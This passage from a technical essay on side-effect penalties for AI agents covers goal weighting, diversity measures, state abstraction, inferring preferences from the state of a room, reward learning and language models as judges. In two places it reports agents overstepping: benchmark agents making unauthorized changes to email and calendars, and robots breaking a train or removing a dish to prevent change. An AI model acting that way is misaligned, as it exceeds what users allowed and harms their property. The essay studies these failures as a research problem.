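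Giving each object a fixed share of the weight is a reasonable compromise for a designer who knows little. If an object has weight w and k possible conditions, the penalty for freezing it in one condition is w(1 − 1/k), which is between w/2 and w. The penalty for freezing a trivial object with many conditions is therefore at most twice the penalty for freezing an important one with the same weight. But breaking the vase is penalized more than gluing the pebble only if the vase gets more than about 66 percent of the weight, and the structure of the flat gives the designer no reason to assign it that much.

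Objects and features can have duplicates too. If the pebble's 100 places form a 10-by-10 grid, a designer might list its row and its column as separate features. If the vase, the row and the column each get a third of the weight, the penalty is 0.17 for breaking the vase and 0.6 for gluing the pebble.

A neutral distribution gives the event "the vase is broken" the same weight as "the vase is intact", so half of the vase's weight also goes to an event that hardly anyone wants.

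Events about single objects have the advantage of avoiding saturation. Gluing the pebble leaves "the vase is intact" attainable, so the penalty for breaking the vase is the same before and after. But if all 102 events had equal weight, adding the logarithm would make that penalty increase from log₂(102/101), or 0.014 bits, before the robot glued the pebble to log₂(3/2), or 0.58 bits, afterward. The logarithm keeps the penalty constant only if each goal combines a condition of the vase with a place for the pebble, as the axiom about adding up powers assumes.

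### Counting similar goals as less than two

A designer may not want to decide whether two goals are the same or different. Ecologists face a similar problem when they measure biodiversity, since ten nearly identical species of beetle make a forest less diverse than ten very different animals. Leinster and Cobbold introduced a measure in 2012 that takes such similarities into account, which *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) describes in detail. Applied to goals instead of species, it is

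D = ( Σᵢ pᵢ · ( Σⱼ Zᵢⱼ · pⱼ )^(q−1) )^(1/(1−q))

Here pᵢ is the weight on goal i, and Zᵢⱼ is the similarity of goals i and j, from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical. The inner sum is what *Multiscale Structure in Eco-Evolutionary Dynamics* (2015) calls the ordinariness of i, which is high if much of the weight is on similar goals. A larger q makes the result less sensitive to goals with little weight. (At q = 1 the formula needs a limit.)

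*Spread* (2012) explains that D lies between 1 and the number of species, so it can serve as an effective number of species. Here the species are goals, and if they all have equal weight and nothing in common, D equals the number of goals.

To apply this to the flat, we can treat each reachable state as a goal and give every goal equal weight. *Representational Rényi heterogeneity* (2019) gives a standard way to turn distances into similarities, Z = e^(−uδ), where δ is the distance and u is a scaling factor. We can reuse the distances from the partial-credit example, which were 0.01 for a difference in the pebble's place and about 5 for a difference in the vase's condition.

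| Shortcuts the robot takes | States still reachable | Effective number, u = 1 | Effective number, u = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 200 | 2.01 | 5.34 |
| Breaks the vase | 100 | 1.01 | 2.67 |
| Glues the pebble | 2 | 1.99 | 2.00 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With u at 1, the 200 states count as about two goals, one for each condition of the vase. If the penalty is the drop in log₂ D, it is 0.99 bits for breaking the vase, whether or not the robot has already glued the pebble, and only 0.01 bits for gluing the pebble. With u at 100, the penalty is 1.42 bits for gluing the pebble and 1 bit for breaking the vase. Changing the scaling factor alone can therefore reverse which action gets the larger penalty.

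All the states in this example are equally ordinary, so q makes no difference. It would matter if we left out the pebble and distinguished nine very similar shard patterns. The penalty for breaking the vase would then be 0.95 bits with q at 0, close to the 0.99 bits without the patterns. With q at 2 it would be only 0.28 bits, because nine-tenths of the weight would be on broken states. A designer worried about near-duplicates should therefore prefer a low q.

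The designer has to supply the weights, a similarity for every pair of goals, and q. Biologists can base similarity on independent evidence, and *Maximizing diversity in biology and beyond* (2015) lists DNA and the time since two species diverged among the options. There is no such evidence for goals, because two goals are similar to the extent that a bystander would accept one in place of the other.

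*Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation* (2026) uses the measure to assess the variety of places in AI-generated images. But none of the side-effect penalties described so far uses it, so its good results in the flat example come only from arithmetic. Krakovna and colleagues' partial-credit variant comes closest to using it.

### Merging states that behave alike

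State abstraction, which means treating a group of states as one, offers another way to remove duplicates. Bisimulation is a strict form of it. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) gives the standard definition, under which two states s and s′ can belong to the same class only if, for every action a and every class K,

r(s, a) = r(s′, a)

Σ P(u | s, a) = Σ P(u | s′, a)

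Both sums run over the states u in K. In words, every action must give the same immediate reward in both states, and its probability of leading to any given class must be the same from both states.

*Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (2012) describes how a program can find the classes. The program starts with all states in one class, separates those with different rewards, and then keeps splitting any class whose members have different chances of moving to the other classes. *Methods for computing state similarity in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) notes that this takes polynomial time, so the work doesn't grow exponentially with the number of states.

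Suppose the reward is 1 when the vase is intact and 0 when it is broken. The program separates the 200 states into two classes and stops, because the pebble's position affects neither the reward nor what can happen to the vase. If each class is a goal with equal weight, the penalty is 0.5 for breaking the vase and 0 for gluing the pebble.

The designer could get the same result by leaving the pebble out of the description, but bisimulation is safer. If putting the pebble in one place keeps a wobbly shelf from falling on the vase, the program separates that place from the others, even though the reward depends only on the vase.

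However, the designer has to supply a reward function, and exact bisimulation is very sensitive to it. According to *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces* (2012), slight changes in rewards or probabilities can produce vastly different classes. Suppose the pebble moves one place at a time along a row, and the reward is 0.001 higher when it is at one end. The program separates that end from the rest, then the place next to it, and so on along the row. All 200 states end up in separate classes, and the penalty for gluing the pebble is 0.99 again.

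Bisimulation metrics address this by measuring how different two states are instead of only whether they are equivalent, so a tiny difference in reward leads to a small distance. A designer could use these distances to calculate the similarities in Leinster and Cobbold's measure instead of judging every pair of states by hand. None of the side-effect penalties described so far uses bisimulation.

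It is awkward to require a reward function, because the designer needs a goal distribution when nobody knows what bystanders want. *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (2021) extends the theory to labels on states and to the discounted probability of reaching an event, which fits event goals better. The designer could label states "vase intact" or "smoke alarm working" without saying how much each is worth. A program could then merge states that share the same labels and have the same chances of reaching states with other labels. The designer would still have to choose the labels, and giving each of the pebble's 100 places its own label would bring back all the duplicates.

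## Inferring bystanders' goals from the state of the environment

A neutral goal distribution gives the goal of a broken vase as much weight as the goal of an intact one, although the vases in people's homes are nearly all intact. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, treat facts like this as evidence of what people want. People have already been arranging a place to suit themselves by the time a robot arrives. If a fragile vase on a busy path is still intact, someone has probably been taking care not to break it.

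*Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) argues by elimination that an intact vase on a busy path is evidence that someone wants it intact. A person who wanted the vase broken would have broken it, and a person who didn't care would probably have knocked it over at some point. The argument depends on the fact that keeping the vase intact takes effort, so it seldom happens unless someone wants it. Dust settles whatever people want, so a dusty vase is not evidence that anybody likes dust.

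### A Bayesian update for the vase

This argument can be quantified with Bayes' rule: the probability of each hypothesis after an observation is proportional to its prior probability times the chance of that observation if the hypothesis is true. Suppose the vase in the flat stands in a narrow hallway, the tenant has walked past it 20 times, and the robot starts with three equally likely hypotheses about the tenant. The breakage rates are assumptions.

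| What the tenant wants | Prior | Chance of breaking the vase on each pass | Chance it is intact after 20 passes | Probability once the robot sees it intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vase intact | 1/3 | 1% | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Doesn't care | 1/3 | 10% | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| The vase broken | 1/3 | 50% | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |

The strength of the evidence depends on how often the tenant could have broken the vase. The probability that the tenant wants it intact is 0.41 after one pass, 0.60 after five and 0.99 after fifty. The strength of the evidence also depends on where the vase stands. If even a careless tenant has only a 1 percent chance of breaking it on each pass, the robot can rule out a tenant who wants it broken, but a tenant who wants it intact and one who doesn't care remain equally likely.

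One look at the pebble, by contrast, is evidence of where a tenant who cares would want it, but not of whether the tenant cares. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the tenant doesn't care where the pebble is, in which case it is equally likely to be in any of its 100 places. Otherwise the tenant wants it in one particular place, with all 100 equally likely. It is in that place 90 percent of the time, and the rest of the time it is equally likely to be in any of the other 99. When the robot sees the pebble, the probability that the tenant doesn't care stays at 0.5. The probability that the tenant wants it where it is rises to 0.45, and the remaining 0.05 is the probability that the tenant wants it somewhere else.

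These probabilities can serve as weights. Each object gets half the total weight, as in one of the earlier groupings. A tenant who doesn't care about an object loses nothing when the robot damages it.

| Shortcut | Penalty with neutral weights | Penalty with inferred weights |
|---|---|---|
| Break the vase | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Glue the pebble where it lies | 0.495 | 0.025 |

If each shortcut saves 1 unit of reward, the robot now spares the vase when β is above 2.3 and the pebble only when β is above 40. It can infer that vases matter more than pebbles without being told, but it needs to know how easily vases break, how often the tenant walks past, and that it should distinguish "intact" from "broken".

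### How RLSP reconstructs the past

Three hypotheses are easy to check by hand, but a robot in a richer world has to consider a continuous range of rewards and an enormous number of possible pasts. Shah and colleagues devised an algorithm for this, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP). It assumes that a person, Alice, acted for T steps before the robot arrived, and that the robot sees only the final state s₀.

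Alice's reward for a state is a weighted sum of its features:

r(s) = θ · f(s)

Here f(s) is a list of numeric features, such as how many vases are broken and whether Alice is standing on a carpet. The parameters θ measure how much she likes or dislikes each feature, and the algorithm has to find them.

It also needs a model of how Alice acts. RLSP assumes that she usually picks good actions but sometimes makes mistakes:

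π(a | s) = exp( Q(s, a) − V(s) ), with V(s) = ln Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) is essentially the total reward Alice can expect if she takes action a in state s and then keeps acting in the same imperfect way. If one of two actions is worth 3 units more than the other, she picks it about 20 times as often. If they are worth the same, she is equally likely to pick either.

A complete past τ is a sequence of states and actions that ends in s₀. Its probability is the probability of its first state, multiplied at every step by the chance that Alice took that action and the chance that the action had that result. The likelihood of the observed state is the sum over all such pasts:

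p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(τ | θ)

RLSP looks for the θ that makes this likelihood as high as possible, and it improves its guess step by step in the direction of the gradient:

∇ ln p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(τ | s₀, θ) · ∇ ln p(τ | θ)

Each past counts in proportion to its probability, given the observed state and the current guess. If every action has a certain outcome, the gradient for one past is simple. It is the total of the features along that past, minus the total that the algorithm would expect from someone with the guessed reward who started in the same place. (Random outcomes require a correction term.)

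Suppose the current guess is that Alice likes broken vases. The robot sees an intact vase, so no possible past contains a broken one, but a simulated Alice with this reward would break it. This mismatch lowers the estimated reward for broken vases, and the adjustments stop when the simulated behavior matches the reconstructed past. Dynamic programming computes the sum over possible pasts one time step at a time, without listing every past. A prior on θ adds a term to the gradient.

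RLSP produces a single best estimate of θ, but a penalty over many goals needs a distribution. Shah and colleagues describe a sampling method that approximates the distribution over θ. In early tests it was slower and noisier than RLSP, and they averaged its samples into one reward instead of using them as a distribution. They suggest that a robot could use the full distribution to act cautiously or to decide what to ask Alice.

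### Combining the inferred reward with the task

The robot adds the two rewards:

θ_final = θ_Alice + λ · θ_task

The number λ sets how much the task counts. This sum rewards the robot directly for the features that Alice seems to like, whereas the penalties described so far measure lost options.

The inferred reward is usually highest in the state that Alice left behind, so a robot that followed only this reward would often do nothing. Shah calls this a "status quo bias" in *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, a dissertation on the method.

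Shah and colleagues also tried using the task reward as the center of the prior on θ. This looks more principled, but it assumes that Alice was already pursuing something like the robot's task, and people usually assign a task because they want something to change. The method performed about as well as adding the inferred reward to the task reward, with some evidence that adding was slightly more robust.

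A more promising idea is to split the inferred reward into one part for Alice's errand, such as going to a particular door, and another for the things she wants left alone, such as vases. Shah and Krasheninnikov expect the second part to be largely the same for many people, so a program could separate the two parts by comparing people who have different errands. A side-effect penalty needs only the second part, but neither paper implements the split.

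### Tests in five small worlds

Shah and colleagues tested RLSP in five gridworlds. In four of them the robot's task is to go to a purple door.

- In the room with a vase, the shortest path to the door runs over the vase. Alice walked around it.
- In the toy train world, a train also runs around a track and breaks if the robot steps on it.
- In the apple world, the robot has no stated task. Alice has put two apples in a basket near some trees, and the robot should go on picking.
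- In the battery world, the train stops after ten steps without a fresh battery. Alice has used one of the two batteries. The easy version rewards the robot for keeping the train running, and the hard version leaves this out of the stated reward.
- In the room with a far-away vase, the vase is on the robot's path but was nowhere near Alice's.

They compared RLSP with three other methods: following the task reward alone, penalizing any change in the features since the robot's arrival, and undiscounted relative reachability with inaction as the baseline. They tuned the tradeoff for each method. The robot knew Alice's starting state.

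| World | Task reward alone | Penalty for any change | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase | fail | pass | pass | pass |
| Toy train | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Apples | fail | fail | fail | pass |
| Batteries, easy | pass | only with a small penalty | only with a small penalty | pass |
| Batteries, hard | fail | fail | fail | pass |
| Far-away vase | fail | pass | pass | fail |

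The value of this evidence is clearest in the hard battery world. Relative reachability penalizes using up a battery because doing so is irreversible. RLSP infers from the missing battery and the running train that Alice approves of using up a battery to run it. This inference rests partly on a mistake, because RLSP also infers that she dislikes batteries. Disliking batteries would have led to nearly the same state as wanting the train to run.

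In the far-away room, Alice had no reason to go near the vase, so the unbroken vase is hardly evidence of her preferences. RLSP therefore gives broken vases a weight near zero, and the robot walks over the vase.

These worlds show that the idea can work, but they make the inference easy because the robot knows exactly how its environment behaves and someone has already chosen the features. A feature that counts broken vases avoids most of the problems caused by weighting all states equally, and relative reachability was not given such features.

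### Wrong assumptions about the past

A real robot will seldom know where Alice started or how long she has been acting. When Shah and colleagues replaced the known starting state with a uniform prior over all states, the robot still behaved well in the first four worlds. It inferred a weaker dislike of broken vases, because in many of the newly possible pasts Alice never had a chance to break one. It also stopped inferring that Alice liked carpets, a spurious result that had arisen because she usually crossed a carpet in the few pasts that fit the known start.

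The uniform prior also led the robot to avoid the vase in the far-away room, but only because the robot considered a past that never happened. If Alice had started at the purple door, her shortest route would have gone through the vase, so the intact vase again becomes evidence of her preferences.

The assumed length of the past, T, matters more. If T is too short, almost any goal could explain Alice's one or two actions, so the robot learns little. If T is too long, the robot still learns what to leave alone, since a vase that survived for longer is stronger evidence that Alice took care not to break it, but it gets worse at learning what to do. For example, two apples picked in 100 steps suggest that Alice hardly wanted apples. At worst, the robot did about as well as it did with the task reward alone. Shah and colleagues caution that this robustness may be specific to their gridworlds,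 because people in the real world make long plans and a short T captures only part of them.

Overestimating T is therefore safer than underestimating it in a side-effect penalty. In the hallway example, a robot that assumes 50 passes when there were only five is overconfident, but the error leads it to protect the vase.

### Replacing the exact model with learned ones

RLSP has to go through every state, which is impossible for a robot with continuous joint positions. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, developed a version called Deep RLSP that samples possible pasts instead. One neural network guesses which action Alice has just taken, and another guesses which state she took it in. By alternating between them, the program works backward from s₀. It then simulates forward from the earliest state it reached, using the policy for the current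 reward, and adjusts θ by

(average features on the way back) − (average features on the way forward)

An autoencoder supplies the features because the program can't learn them from the same gradient. With only one observed state, it would probably learn a reward of 1 for that state and 0 for all others, which is the goal distribution the reversibility penalty uses.

In the five gridworlds, Deep RLSP behaved just as RLSP did, including the failure in the far-away room. But Lindner and colleagues had to supply the original features by hand, because a door in those worlds is just a location and nothing would lead an autoencoder to single it out.

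They also tried a shortcut that skips the past and rewards states for resembling s₀. It failed in several gridworlds. In the battery world, it led to the conclusion that nobody should use up batteries. It failed with the vase because the feature counted broken vases. There were none, so the feature got a weight of zero. They expect that a feature counting intact vases would have worked.

The larger tests used simulated bodies in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Lindner and colleagues trained a policy on the true reward, took a single state from its behavior and tested whether each method could recover the skill from that state. They also tested GAIL, a standard imitation method, but gave it the action taken in that state and the next state as well. The scores are averages over three runs.

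| Task | Trained on the true reward | Deep RLSP | Resemblance to s₀ | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole | 1,000 | 303 | 6 | 1,000 |
| Two-legged "cheetah" runs forward | 13,236 | 4,591 | 6,466 | −288 |
| Cheetah runs backward | 13,361 | 5,730 | 12,443 | −335 |
| One-legged hopper, with a penalty for falling | 3,363 | 1,850 | 2,537 | 990 |

The shortcut beat the full Deep RLSP algorithm on three of the four tasks, probably because one snapshot of a running body includes the speed of its joints and so is already a good specification of running. But from one state, Deep RLSP learned the less obvious skill of balancing the cheetah on its front leg, which the shortcut could not do. Deep RLSP needed 50 states to learn to jump.

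The program could reliably reconstruct at most ten past steps. With up to 30, errors in the backward models accumulated and the results got worse. Ten steps are enough to capture a leap, but an intact vase in a home is good evidence of what people want only because it has survived for months. None of the MuJoCo tests involved side effects, so the evidence that this approach prevents them still comes from the gridworlds.

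### Other ways to read a snapshot

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose a different likelihood. They treat the observed state as people's choice among all possible states. In their example, a pristine carpet means that people chose to walk around it. The probability of a state is proportional to the exponential of the average reward over all the pasts that lead to it. RLSP instead adds up the probabilities of those pasts.

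If a tenant doesn't care about anything, every state has the same average reward, so the formula makes every state equally likely. An intact vase would then be as likely in a busy hallway as in a locked cupboard, whereas RLSP's sum accounts for how easily a careless person would have broken it.

Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past*, come closer to a goal distribution. Their program takes one snapshot of a person on the way somewhere and gives a probability for each possible goal. In one test, a figure in a 7-by-7 grid is heading for one of three gems. The program samples paths backward from the snapshot and forward to each goal. Longer paths count for less, because a snapshot taken at a random moment is less likely to catch any particular point on them. An earlier method needed more than 300,000 samples per goal in that grid, while this one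 needs 10. Its answers matched people's judgments in three studies, although the goals were places to reach or words to spell, not things to leave alone.

Recent work on household robots uses messier evidence. *ConSOR*, a 2023 system, infers where objects belong from the ones already put away. *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (Ramachandruni and Chernova, 2025) uses 432 arrangements of pantries, fridges and other furniture, collected from 72 people. Models that used both earlier arrangements and the current one predicted placements better than models that used only one or the other. Real people were also less consistent than the rule-following users invented for earlier datasets. One person put the peanut butter on different shelves on different occasions, so a robot that saw only one arrangement could easily mistake a passing choice for a firm preference.

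*Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (2025) examines four possible reasons for putting an object in a particular place: practicality, habit, keeping similar things together and common sense. A robot deciding what it may move would need to tell these apart, since someone may not mind if it moves an object that was put there out of habit.

### What the state cannot reveal

The inference works only for things that people could have changed and had some reason to change. A tenant who depends on the smoke alarm and one who has never thought about it both leave it on the ceiling, so its presence barely changes the probability that a tenant values it. Shah and colleagues give the example of atmospheric oxygen, which everyone needs. Human effort didn't put it there, so RLSP would not infer that anyone wants it. They consider this a minor problem for household robots but potentially an important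 one for more capable systems.

People who lack the power to shape a place are a harder case, because the robot may draw the wrong conclusion instead of none. Suppose that a building has no ramp, and that the robot thinks it equally likely that a resident does or doesn't want one. If it assumes that 90 percent of residents who wanted a ramp would have had one built, the missing ramp lowers the probability from 50 percent to

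0.1 / (0.1 + 1) ≈ 9 percent

If the resident had no say, the probability should have stayed at 50 percent. RLSP is prone to this error because it attributes the whole state to one person, so a penalty meant to protect bystanders could mainly protect whoever arranged the room. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that a real environment results from many people who constrain one another, and they expect this to require new algorithms.

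Accidents mislead the robot too. In the hallway example, even a careful tenant has an 18 percent chance of breaking the vase within 20 passes. If the robot arrives to find it broken, its estimate of the probability that the tenant cares about vases falls from 33 to 9 percent, so it will be less careful with the next one. Neglect has a similar effect. Lindner and colleagues mention a man whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it, which makes it hard to infer how clean he would like it to be.

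The state also reflects what people wanted in the past, so it contains little evidence about a hobby that the tenant will take up next year. Yet the future-task method is meant to protect such goals. Unfinished plans can lead to wrong inferences too, because RLSP assumes that Alice's efforts ended just as the robot arrived. If she left a ladder in the hallway halfway through a paint job, it would look like something she wants there.

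### The starting state as a baseline

Krakovna and colleagues object that the method in effect uses the starting state as its baseline. They would therefore expect it to make the agent interfere wherever things change by themselves, as in the sushi restaurant.

The toy train example is a partial answer. The robot penalized for any change from the starting state immediately broke the train to keep it from moving. RLSP gave no weight to the train's position, because the train moves regardless of what Alice wants. The battery world supports the same answer, since the robot there uses up something that was present at the start.

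But a bystander, unlike a train, may have a goal they haven't achieved yet. If a dish has only just appeared on the belt, a robot that knows how belts work has no reason to think anyone wants it uneaten. If the dish has been within the customer's reach for several steps, RLSP could conclude that the customer prefers it uneaten, and the robot might take it away. None of the five worlds tests this, because nobody else acts in them once the robot has started.

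A designer can avoid much of the problem by using the state only to choose the weights and keeping inaction as the baseline. In deterministic worlds, this baseline removes the future-task method's incentive to interfere, whatever the weights are. A mistaken belief about the customer's appetite would then affect which side effects the robot avoids, but would not give it a reason to take the dish. None of these papers tests this combination. Shah similarly suggests that a robot treat what it infers from the state as a prior belief and update it as it interacts with the person.

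## Learning the distribution from human behavior and language models

The state of a flat is indirect evidence of what its tenant wants, because a robot has to guess how the flat came to look that way. If the robot watches the tenant, it can see the tenant's choices directly. If the tenant carries a box the long way around a vase when a shorter route was open, the vase probably matters to them.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behavior. Its Bayesian version assigns a probability to every candidate reward function, so the result can serve directly as a goal distribution. Goal recognition also uses behavior, but it assigns probabilities to a list of outcomes that someone may be trying to bring about.

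### The likelihood of a choice

Jeon and colleagues treat many kinds of behavior as a choice c from a set of options. The probability of the choice, if the person's reward function is r, is

P(c | r) = exp( b · r(c) ) / Σ exp( b · r(c′) )

The sum runs over all the options c′ that the person had. The number b is the rationality parameter, which many papers write as β. At 0 the person picks at random, and at high values they almost always pick the best option. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each reward function:

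P(r | c) ∝ P(c | r) · P(r)

Suppose the detour around the vase lowers the tenant's utility by 1 unit. The risk of walking straight past it lowers utility by 3 units for a tenant who cares about the vase and by 0 for one who doesn't. The robot initially considers both kinds of tenant equally likely, then sees the tenant take one detour.

| Rationality b | Chance of a detour if the tenant cares | Chance if the tenant doesn't care | Probability that the tenant cares |
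|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.007 | 0.99 |

The same detour can be almost worthless or nearly conclusive as evidence, depending on b. In the limit as b goes to infinity, each choice rules out every reward function it contradicts, so a single mistake by the tenant could eliminate their real goal.

The inference also depends on which options the person had. If a chair was blocking the direct route, the detour is no evidence about the vase. Jeon and colleagues warn that a program may assume the wrong options when nobody has stated them. Their formula has the advantage of also covering deliberate feedback, such as switching a robot off as it approaches the vase. The person could have let it continue, so the robot can infer that stopping was better.

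Many programs keep only the most likely reward function, because summing over all of them takes too much computation. This is a poor basis for a side-effect penalty: if three goals have probabilities of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, a penalty based on the first leaves the other two unprotected, although there is a 60 percent chance that one of them is correct.

Population data can supply the prior P(r). If 80 of 100 tenants in a survey care about their vases, the robot can start at 0.8, and observing one detour with b = 1 raises this to 0.93. The robot has only the survey figure for a bystander it has never watched.

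### Learning the weights on states

When Krakovna and colleagues suggested learning the state weights in relative reachability from human feedback, they did not work out the details. One way to do it would be to describe two accidents, A and B, and ask which is worse. With d for the penalty under the current weights, a model of the answers is

P(A is worse) = 1 / ( 1 + exp( −b · (d(A) − d(B)) ) )

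A program could then adjust the weights until these probabilities fit the answers.

In the flat, this could not teach the robot that the pebble is unimportant. Gluing the pebble in one place leaves two states reachable, so the penalty is 1 minus the weight on those two states. Across the 100 places where the robot could glue it, the weights on the reachable states add up to 1, so the average penalty is 0.99 whatever the weights are. If the tenant answers that breaking the vase is worse, the program can fit the answer only by putting nearly all the weight on states with an intact vase, or by inferring that the tenant wants the pebble exactly where it lies. Weights on events such as "the vase is intact" avoid this problem because they can represent indifference to the pebble.

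Nobody appears to have published weights for a reachability penalty that were learned from human behavior or language models. The closest work is *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024), in which a robot starts out assuming that none of its actions has side effects. It groups similar states and asks a person about some states from each group, favoring groups where its earlier predictions were wrong. It also chooses the type of feedback, which can be approval of an action, a correction, a ranking of two actions, a demonstration or the person's gaze. A classifier then extends the answers to other states, with a penalty of 0 for no side effect, 5 for a mild one (such as breaking a vase on a carpet) and 10 for a severe one (such as breaking a vase on a hard floor).

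They tested this in four simulated domains and assumed the feedback was always accurate. The learned penalty is also attached to an action in a state, not to a goal. A robot that has learned not to walk into the vase has not learned what the tenant would lose, so it may not recognize a different way of causing the same loss.

Learning from comparisons also requires a model of how people answer. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) tested such models on 1,812 human comparisons of short stretches of behavior. A common assumption is that people add up the reward within each stretch. A more flexible model, which could also consider the values of the start and end states, gave a weight of 0.34 to the reward collected, 0.32 to the value of the end state and −0.18 to the value of the start state. People apparently care almost as much about what remains attainable afterward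 as about what happened during the stretch. That is encouraging for side-effect penalties, which depend on such judgments, but a program that assumes people only add up reward would misinterpret their answers.

### Language models as a source of goals

Bayesian inference needs a list of candidate goals, which is hard to write by hand outside a toy world. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to generate 20 hypotheses about which restaurants a person prefers. The model then estimated how likely each of the person's moves would be under each hypothesis, and the researchers combined these estimates using Bayes' rule.

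In the test, a person passes an open Chinese restaurant, walks on until a Japanese one comes into view, and then returns to eat at the Chinese one. If the Japanese restaurant is closed, the person most likely prefers Japanese food, then Chinese, then Mexican. If it is open, the behavior fits no firm preference, and the best fits are three looser hypotheses, such as choosing at random. The table gives the average probability each method assigns to the best-fitting hypotheses over 10 runs.

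| Method | Japanese restaurant closed (one hypothesis fits) | Japanese restaurant open (three fit) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's estimates combined by Bayes' rule | 48.4% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4o reasoning step by step | 11.9% | 28.6% |
| ReAct, a method with repeated reasoning | 3.7% | 21.7% |
| Reflexion, a method with self-review | 0.3% | 10.4% |
| GPT-4o asked directly | 1.2% | 12.6% |

ReAct and Reflexion assigned increasing probability to Chinese food being the person's favorite, which was the obvious inference from where the person ended up. Newer models may need less help, but the experiment is a good reason not to trust a language model's stated probabilities without checking them.

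Other projects divide the work similarly. In *AutoToM* (2025), a language model suggests a small set of possible mental states and estimates the probabilities that link them to behavior. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) applies the idea to a robot that builds something with a person without knowing the person's target. The language model predicts what the person would do for each possible target and compares these predictions with what they did. The robot's planner receives the whole distribution over targets.

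For a side-effect penalty, the list of goals may matter more than how their probabilities are calculated. A goal missing from the list has probability zero, and no later evidence can raise it. A language model may also phrase one preference in several ways, which again adds near-duplicate goals to the list.

A language model will probably suggest goals that people often write about. If asked why a tenant might want a vase, it is more likely to mention flowers than a relative's ashes. No one seems to have measured this skew directly for side-effect penalties. The restaurant results above can't measure it, because Gelpí and colleagues gave all 20 hypotheses the same prior probability, though they separately report results with GPT-4o's own priors. A designer could reduce the harm from this skew by reserving some probability for unlisted goals, for instance by spreading it over broad events.

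### Language models as judges of side effects

A designer could also skip the list and ask a language model which effects matter. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this. People wrote pairs of similar instructions for computer tasks and recorded themselves carrying out each one. Swapping the recordings within a pair produced runs that looked complete but didn't follow the instruction. In 232 of the 1,373 test items, the run achieved the main goal but caused harm, risk or another unwanted consequence.

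The best judge was GPT-5.5 with tools for searching the recordings. On the harder items, it accepted 71.8 percent of the good runs and rejected 90.0 percent of the bad ones. Every main judge identified side effects less often than any other kind of error. Identifying one required both rejecting the run and naming a side effect as the reason, so judges may have detected that something was wrong more often than this suggests. In one recording, the person posted an update to an all-staff channel, which was not part of the instruction. Claude Opus 4.7 accepted the run and GPT-5.5 rejected it.

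In a control experiment without the instruction, the model Qwen 3.6 27B rated 98.9 percent of both the good and the bad runs as successful. Part of the difficulty is that, as with the bucket of water, the judge couldn't tell from the event alone whether it was harmful. It needed to know what somebody wanted, and here the instruction contained that information. This benchmark doesn't cover the harder case of a bystander who has given no instruction.

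*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures agents' actions rather than their judgments. Eleven language models carried out 201 tasks with email, calendars and support tickets, and made unauthorized changes in 15.2 percent of runs. The rate was 38.8 percent when the request was ambiguous and averaged 8.4 percent otherwise. The agents did worst when they had to guess what the user meant, and a prior over goals requires the same kind of guess. But these failures don't necessarily show that the models guessed badly, because an agent can recognize a harmful effect and still cause it.

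### Behavior does not separate goals from biases

All these methods assume something about how people turn goals into actions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that this assumption can't be learned from the behavior itself. The paper describes a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. An observer sees only the policy, p(R). For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, so behavior alone can't rule out any reward function.

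Suppose that the tenant always walks around the vase. Each row below predicts exactly the same behavior.

| What the tenant wants | How the tenant acts on it | What the tenant loses if the vase breaks |
|---|---|---|
| An intact vase | Picks good actions | The whole value of the goal |
| A broken vase | Always picks the worst action for the goal | Nothing |
| Nothing | Follows a fixed routine | Nothing |
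| To make exactly the moves they make | Takes the highest immediate reward | Nothing |

Watching the tenant for longer doesn't help, because every explanation fits each new observation equally well. Watching a person in new environments can reduce other kinds of ambiguity, but here even complete knowledge of the policy is not enough.

Scientists often choose the simplest of several equally good explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Reversing both the goal and the planner takes only a short addition to the program, so the second row is about as simple as the first. The last two rows are probably simpler than a realistic account of a person, which has to include many specific biases. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.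 Preferring the simplest explanation can therefore lead to the wrong one.

If a robot treats every explanation of human behavior and its mirror image as equally likely, it gives an intact vase and a broken vase the same weight. It therefore ends up with the neutral distribution, no matter how much behavior it observes.

### Joint inference and other replies

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that learning goals is hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and where they act irrationally, and they often agree. To do so, they must share beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. A designer can build these assumptions into the system. For example, nearly everyone would reject the idea that a tenant reliably does the opposite of what they want. Less obvious cases are harder because judgments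 of rationality differ between cultures and even within one person over time. Asking people directly doesn't avoid the problem, since their answers are also behavior to be interpreted, and the order of the questions can change them.

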